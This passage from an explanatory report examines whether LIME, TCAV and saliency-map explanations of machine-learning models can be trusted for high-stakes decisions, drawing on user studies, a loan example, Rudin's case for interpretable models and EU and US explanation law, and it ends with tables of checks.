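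People using the maps identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. When one of the two types of map led people to the correct concept, the other type did not.

Kim and colleagues contrast this with TCAV, whose scores did identify the more important concept, but they did not show participants those scores. The experiment is evidence against those saliency maps, but it did not test whether people would read a TCAV score correctly.

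Explanations of wrong predictions can also be persuasive. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, students rated explanations about equally highly whether the network's prediction was correct or wrong, partly because they had been told to judge only how well an explanation showed the network's reasons. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) gives stronger evidence because it measured what people did. People who saw only an AI's predictions followed the correct ones more often than the wrong ones. Adding explanations written by a language model made people follow the AI more, but their reliance on its wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on its correct ones, and average accuracy did not improve.

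Even a single confidence score can change how people judge an AI's advice. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 healthcare professionals made breast cancer decisions with advice from an AI. When the AI displayed a high confidence score, they trusted it more, relied on it too much and became less accurate. When the score was low, they agreed with the AI less and took longer.

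Practice may not correct this by itself. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK 15 skin lesions each, with an AI's melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. Seeing more cases did not bring participants' trust closer to the AI's performance. Participants also hardly distinguished between how much they trusted a prediction, how trustworthy they found it and how accurate they thought it was, so a trust questionnaire may partly measure people's guesses about accuracy. Every group saw the maps, so we can't tell from this experiment what the maps contributed.

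Changing how people use an explanation may help more than changing the explanation. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and others in which people often accepted an AI's wrong suggestions unless the interface forced them to stop and think. For example, an interface can require a doctor to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's prediction and its explanation.

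## Can a high-stakes decision rest on them?

A decision about someone's loan, prison sentence or diagnosis should not rest on a LIME weight or a TCAV score alone. Developers and auditors can use either method to decide what to test next, and a wrong suggestion then wastes only the time spent testing it. But someone who is given a wrong reason for a refusal usually can't test it and may act on it for months.

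### Finding faults, testing for bias and giving reasons

Developers use explanations to look for faults in a model before anyone depends on it. If LIME highlights ten odd-looking features of a loan model and seven turn out to be harmless, the developer has found three faults with ten tests, and it hardly matters whether the weights were exact. But it is dangerous to treat a list without odd features as proof that the model has no faults. In the study of planted shortcuts described earlier, TCAV did not reveal a shortcut that was missing from its list of concepts.

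An auditor can't clear a model of ethnic bias just because LIME gives ethnicity a weight near zero. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone from one district and accepts everyone else. If 60% of one ethnic group and 20% of another live in that district, the model refuses the two groups at those same rates. It doesn't use ethnicity, so LIME would correctly give ethnicity a weight of about zero even if the table had a column for it. The auditor can find the difference by counting refusals in each group, without any explanation method. LIME can then help explain the difference, since a high weight for the district suggests where it comes from.

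TCAV can give similar leads for images. Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to an image network's "apron" class. But pictures of women and pictures of aprons might share other features, such as a kitchen in the background. The score also doesn't show whether the network makes more mistakes for women or for men. An auditor would have to measure its error rates on pictures of women and men wearing aprons.

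An explanation given to the person affected by a decision has to be right about that person, so a good average is not enough. On the stability scale of Văduva and colleagues, where 1 means no change, SHAP explanations of a model predicting which employees would leave averaged about 0.70. Scores for individual employees ranged from 0 to 0.89, so at least one employee's explanation changed completely. This instability could not be seen from the model's accuracy, which was 87%.

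The training data contributed to the low scores. Văduva and colleagues had added artificial examples of employees who left, because real ones were rare. Without these examples, the same type of model had an average stability score of 0.94 but was slightly less accurate. A developer who rebalances the data to improve predictions should therefore test the explanations again.

### A loan refusal with two different reasons

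Suppose a bank refuses any applicant whose estimated probability of default is above 0.50. One applicant gets 0.58. She owes 18,000 and has been in her job for eight months. The bank runs LIME twice on her application, with these results:

| Condition | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt above 15,000 | 0.128 | 0.114 |
| Less than a year in the job | 0.113 | 0.125 |
| Three or more recent credit applications | 0.061 | 0.058 |

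If the bank's letter gives only the top reason, it will mention her debt after the first run and her short time in the job after the second. The first letter would suggest paying off debt, and the second would suggest waiting. Suppose the two weights average 0.122 and 0.118 over many runs, each with a standard error of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the order will reverse in about four runs out of ten.

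The bank can check both reasons by changing one value at a time in her record and running the model again. Suppose lowering her debt to 10,000 brings the probability down to 0.54, which is still a refusal, while changing her time in the job to two years brings it down to 0.47. If she had received the first letter and paid off 8,000, the bank would have refused her again.

More samples would not solve this problem. The letters would then agree on debt, because it has the slightly higher average weight. But LIME's weights compare averages over thousands of made-up applicants, so they need not match how a particular change would affect her result. A letter that listed both reasons would avoid the contradiction but still wouldn't tell her which change would help.

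LIME's stability on real credit data also gives some reason for concern. Văduva and colleagues report average LIME scores of 0.64 to 0.79 on the same stability scale for German loan applicants, depending on the model. Whatever the cause, an applicant cannot know how the weights would have changed in another run.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

A lender can avoid these problems by choosing a model that people can read directly. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions call for such models.

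Rudin's most general argument is that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, people could use it and discard the model. When an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong. At that rate, a bank that refused 10,000 people would send out 1,000 wrong explanations.

This argument proves less than it seems to, because a statement about a model can be true without describing all of it. For example, "The model refuses everyone from this district" may be exactly right. With LIME, the gap between the surrogate's score and the model's also gives some warning of a poor fit.

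Rudin's stronger argument is that an explanation can match the model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's scores that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that includes race can imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS doesn't use it. She thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. Even then, as with the lender's district, COMPAS could still affect different groups unequally.

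She suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions". The name would suit LIME, whose weights for tabular data are differences between average predictions. It would also make readers less likely to mistake a weight for a description of how the model computes its prediction.

Complicated models cause practical problems as well. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which people enter by hand from a survey. If they make a mistake in 1% of the entries, about 73% of surveys will contain at least one error. A defendant with access to the recorded answers can check them for errors without LIME weights.

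A judge may also need to allow for facts that the model leaves out. Rudin points out that COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know this. A judge couldn't learn this from a LIME explanation with ten features, because a feature missing from the explanation could be absent from the model or have a small weight. With a readable model, the judge could see what it omits.

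### What an interpretable model looks like

One of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules for predicting an arrest within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

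An algorithm found these rules by minimising the number of mistakes plus a penalty for length:

$$\min_{f}\;\left(\frac{\text{training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f\right)$$

Here f is a rule list, n is the number of training cases and λ is the penalty for each additional rule. If λ is 0.01 and n is 1,000, a fourth rule has to correct at least ten mistakes to be worth adding. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but the algorithm solved this problem in under a minute.

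Another of her examples is a scoring table for the risk of arrest within three years of release. A person gets one point for being aged 18 to 24, one for having at least two earlier arrests and one for an arrest under a local ordinance. There is a further point for a longer arrest record, and people aged 40 or over lose a point. The risks in the table follow the formula

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,1 - \text{score}}}$$

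A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a risk of 73.1%. The same person would score 1 at age 30, with a risk of 50%, and 0 at age 45, with a risk of 26.9%. These differences are exact because the table is the model, so no second analysis is necessary. But a readable model can still be unfair. The rule list treats young men differently from young women, and its main advantage here is that a defendant can see this and object.

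The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence against neural networks than it seems, because COMPAS is not a machine-learning model. Rudin says it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The result therefore shows that three rules can match a secret questionnaire. But she also cites studies in which simple and complex machine-learning models predicted new offences about equally well.

### Cost, accuracy and trade secrets

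Kim and colleagues raised cost as an objection to interpretable models. Rudin accepts that these models take more computing and more knowledge of the subject, and that many organisations lack people who can build them, but she argues that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed high-stakes model. Her argument is convincing for a bank that makes thousands of decisions a year, but less so for a small clinic that buys its software.

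There may also be no interpretable model that performs as well as the black box. Rudin says she has never found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, but she is drawing on her own broad experience, not a survey. Her claim is mainly about tables whose columns have a clear meaning. She acknowledges that deep learning has a large advantage for images, though she argues that developers can build some interpretability into those networks too.

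In one project, Rudin and her colleagues predicted failures in New York City's electricity network. On a fixed data set, the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpretable models helped them find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions considerably. Comparisons on fixed data, such as the caffeine example described earlier, miss this benefit. In that example, however, the interpretable models were far less accurate than the best black boxes. Better data might have narrowed the gap, but would not necessarily have closed it.

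Developers sometimes give a model inputs that nobody can interpret. For their bankruptcy model, Provenzano and colleagues converted the description of each company's industry into 300 numbers and then compressed these to five. They report that using the descriptions improved the model. But even an accurate LIME weight for one of the five numbers would be useless to a company's manager. To give understandable reasons, the developers would have to explain the effect of the industry as a whole or use ordinary industry categories.

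Rudin worries most about a commercial obstacle. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but customers could copy a three-rule model for free. She sees no way around this except policy. She proposes that governments could ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well, or require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

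The reporting requirement would be easier to apply because nobody would have to prove that no better simple model exists. A company could still report a carelessly built simple model to make its black box look necessary. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this, but critics would need access to the data to show that a better simple model was possible.

Using explanations only as leads avoids much of Rudin's criticism. She mentions researchers whose network relied on the word "portable" in X-rays, which indicated the type of equipment. She says that an interpretable model, or even an explanation of the black box, would have revealed this. But the experiments with planted tags suggest that people might still have overlooked it.

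### Grading diabetic retinopathy

Kim and colleagues' test on diabetic retinopathy shows how a TCAV result can help as a lead. Their network graded the disease from level 0 (none) to level 4 (most advanced), and they used TCAV to check whether the network was sensitive to the signs doctors look for at each level.

At level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors associate with that level and a low score to a sign that they do not. At level 1, microaneurysms scored high, as expected, but HMA, the type of aneurysm that the doctor wanted the network to give less weight to, also scored fairly high. HMA is more common at level 2, and the network often misgraded level 1 cases as level 2.

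The researchers already knew about the grading errors from the network's predictions. TCAV added a possible cause that the doctor could recognise, and a developer could then test it. But the score itself is only loosely connected to the error. A high score for HMA at level 1 means that a step towards HMA raises the level 1 score for most of those photographs. That would favour the correct grade unless the same step raised the level 2 score by more. The relevant quantity for a photograph x is the difference between two sensitivities:

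$$D(x) = S_{\text{HMA, level 2}}(x) - S_{\text{HMA, level 1}}(x)$$

If a step towards HMA raises the level 2 score at a rate of 0.5 and the level 1 score at 0.2, the difference is 0.3 and the step favours level 2, the wrong grade. If the rates are swapped, the step favours level 1, the correct grade. The level 1 sensitivity is positive in both cases, so the TCAV score does not distinguish them.

A developer could calculate this difference for the photographs that the network graded wrongly. The developer could also test the explanation by retraining the network with more level 1 photographs that contain HMA and checking whether the errors become rarer. Kim and colleagues did not report such a test, so their explanation is plausible but still needs confirmation.

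The agreement at level 4 doesn't justify a diagnosis either. A TCAV score describes the photographs of a whole class and doesn't show whether the network graded a particular patient correctly. Even a network that relies on recognised signs can make mistakes. For example, one sign in the study was scarring from laser treatment, and a network that relied heavily on it could miss patients who had never had the treatment. A hospital deciding whether to trust the grades needs to know how often they are right for patients like its own. TCAV may not even show what the network uses. In the melanoma example, the scores at two layers supported opposite conclusions about rulers.

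### What the law requires

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to give a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

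The article covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III. These include evaluating an individual's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. A model that rates companies, such as the one by Provenzano and colleagues, would fall outside that category.

Article 86(1) doesn't prescribe a method. A TCAV score would be a poor fit because it describes a class and cannot identify the main elements of a decision about one person. A list of LIME weights has a more suitable form, but even a clear explanation would hardly be meaningful if it identified the wrong elements.

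The starting date is less certain. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the original date, 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national oversight. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, both give 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems.

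However, another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the Act's general date is still 2 August 2026 and that the amendments postpone only certain obligations and types of system. The right to an explanation under Article 86 may already apply, because it is separate from the requirements for building a high-risk system. Or it may have no practical effect until December 2027, when the rules for Annex III systems start to apply. A cautious lender would prepare for the earlier date.

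EU data protection law already gives people a related right to an explanation of automated decisions. Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether these explanations had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU Court of Justice partly answered this in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the person was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be.

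The words "actually applied" make it risky to rely on an unchecked surrogate. The court's suggestion about different data is closer to the test in which the bank changed the applicant's debt and time in the job. Rudin has doubts about that approach too, because an explanation such as "you would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" describes the smallest change, but the easiest change differs from person to person and may depend on facts the lender doesn't have. The bank could reduce this problem by describing several changes and letting the applicant choose.

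In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B entitle people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders must meet this duty even when they use complex algorithms, and that those who use post hoc explanations must be able to check their accuracy. The duty to give specific, accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it would remain even if the bureau withdrew the circular.

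Auditors face a different legal problem, because testing for bias often requires sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. The 2026 amendments widen the permission to use such data for this purpose. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a new Article 4a allows it only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be good enough. The organisation must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the storage period ends, and must not give other parties access to it. An outside auditor may therefore have to send tests for the organisation to run instead of receiving the records.

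### Checks before use

Developers can start by testing any odd result directly. Auditors also need to compare outcomes between groups, since an explanation can't rule out indirect discrimination. A lender that gives an applicant reasons should check the explanation for that applicant's case, because good results on other cases don't guarantee that this one is accurate. Someone with an interest in the result can manipulate an explanation, so auditors should repeat the analysis independently where possible.

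The following checks apply to LIME:

| Check | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| Run LIME with several random seeds and compare the weights and their order | Chance decided which reason came top |
| Try other reasonable ranges, patches and kernel widths | The weight depends on the analyst's settings |
| Compare the surrogate's score with the model's, and report R-squared | The surrogate fits the model badly |
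| Change the named feature alone, keep the record realistic and run the model again | The weight gives a wrong idea of what would change this decision |

These apply to TCAV:

| Check | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| Test the concept classifier on new images and compare the scores with those of random CAVs | The vector does not represent any concept reliably |
| Repeat the analysis with different concept images, including some from another source | The score depends on one collection of pictures |
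| Compare the CAVs of related and opposite concepts | The vector carries another concept |
| Calculate scores in several layers and report each one | The conclusion holds in only one layer |
| Measure which concepts occur together in the audit images | A concept gets credit only because it accompanies another, as in the *ICON decomposition* audits |

And these apply to both methods:

| Check | Failure it detects |
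|---|---|
| Add a suspected shortcut to realistic inputs, or remove it, and count how many predictions change | The explanation names something that the model does not use, or misses something that it does |
| Compare refusals and errors between groups | The model discriminates through another feature, such as a district |
| Compare people's decisions with the prediction alone and with the explanation added | The explanation makes people more confident without making them more accurate |
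| Build a careful interpretable model on the same data and publish its accuracy | The black box is unnecessary |
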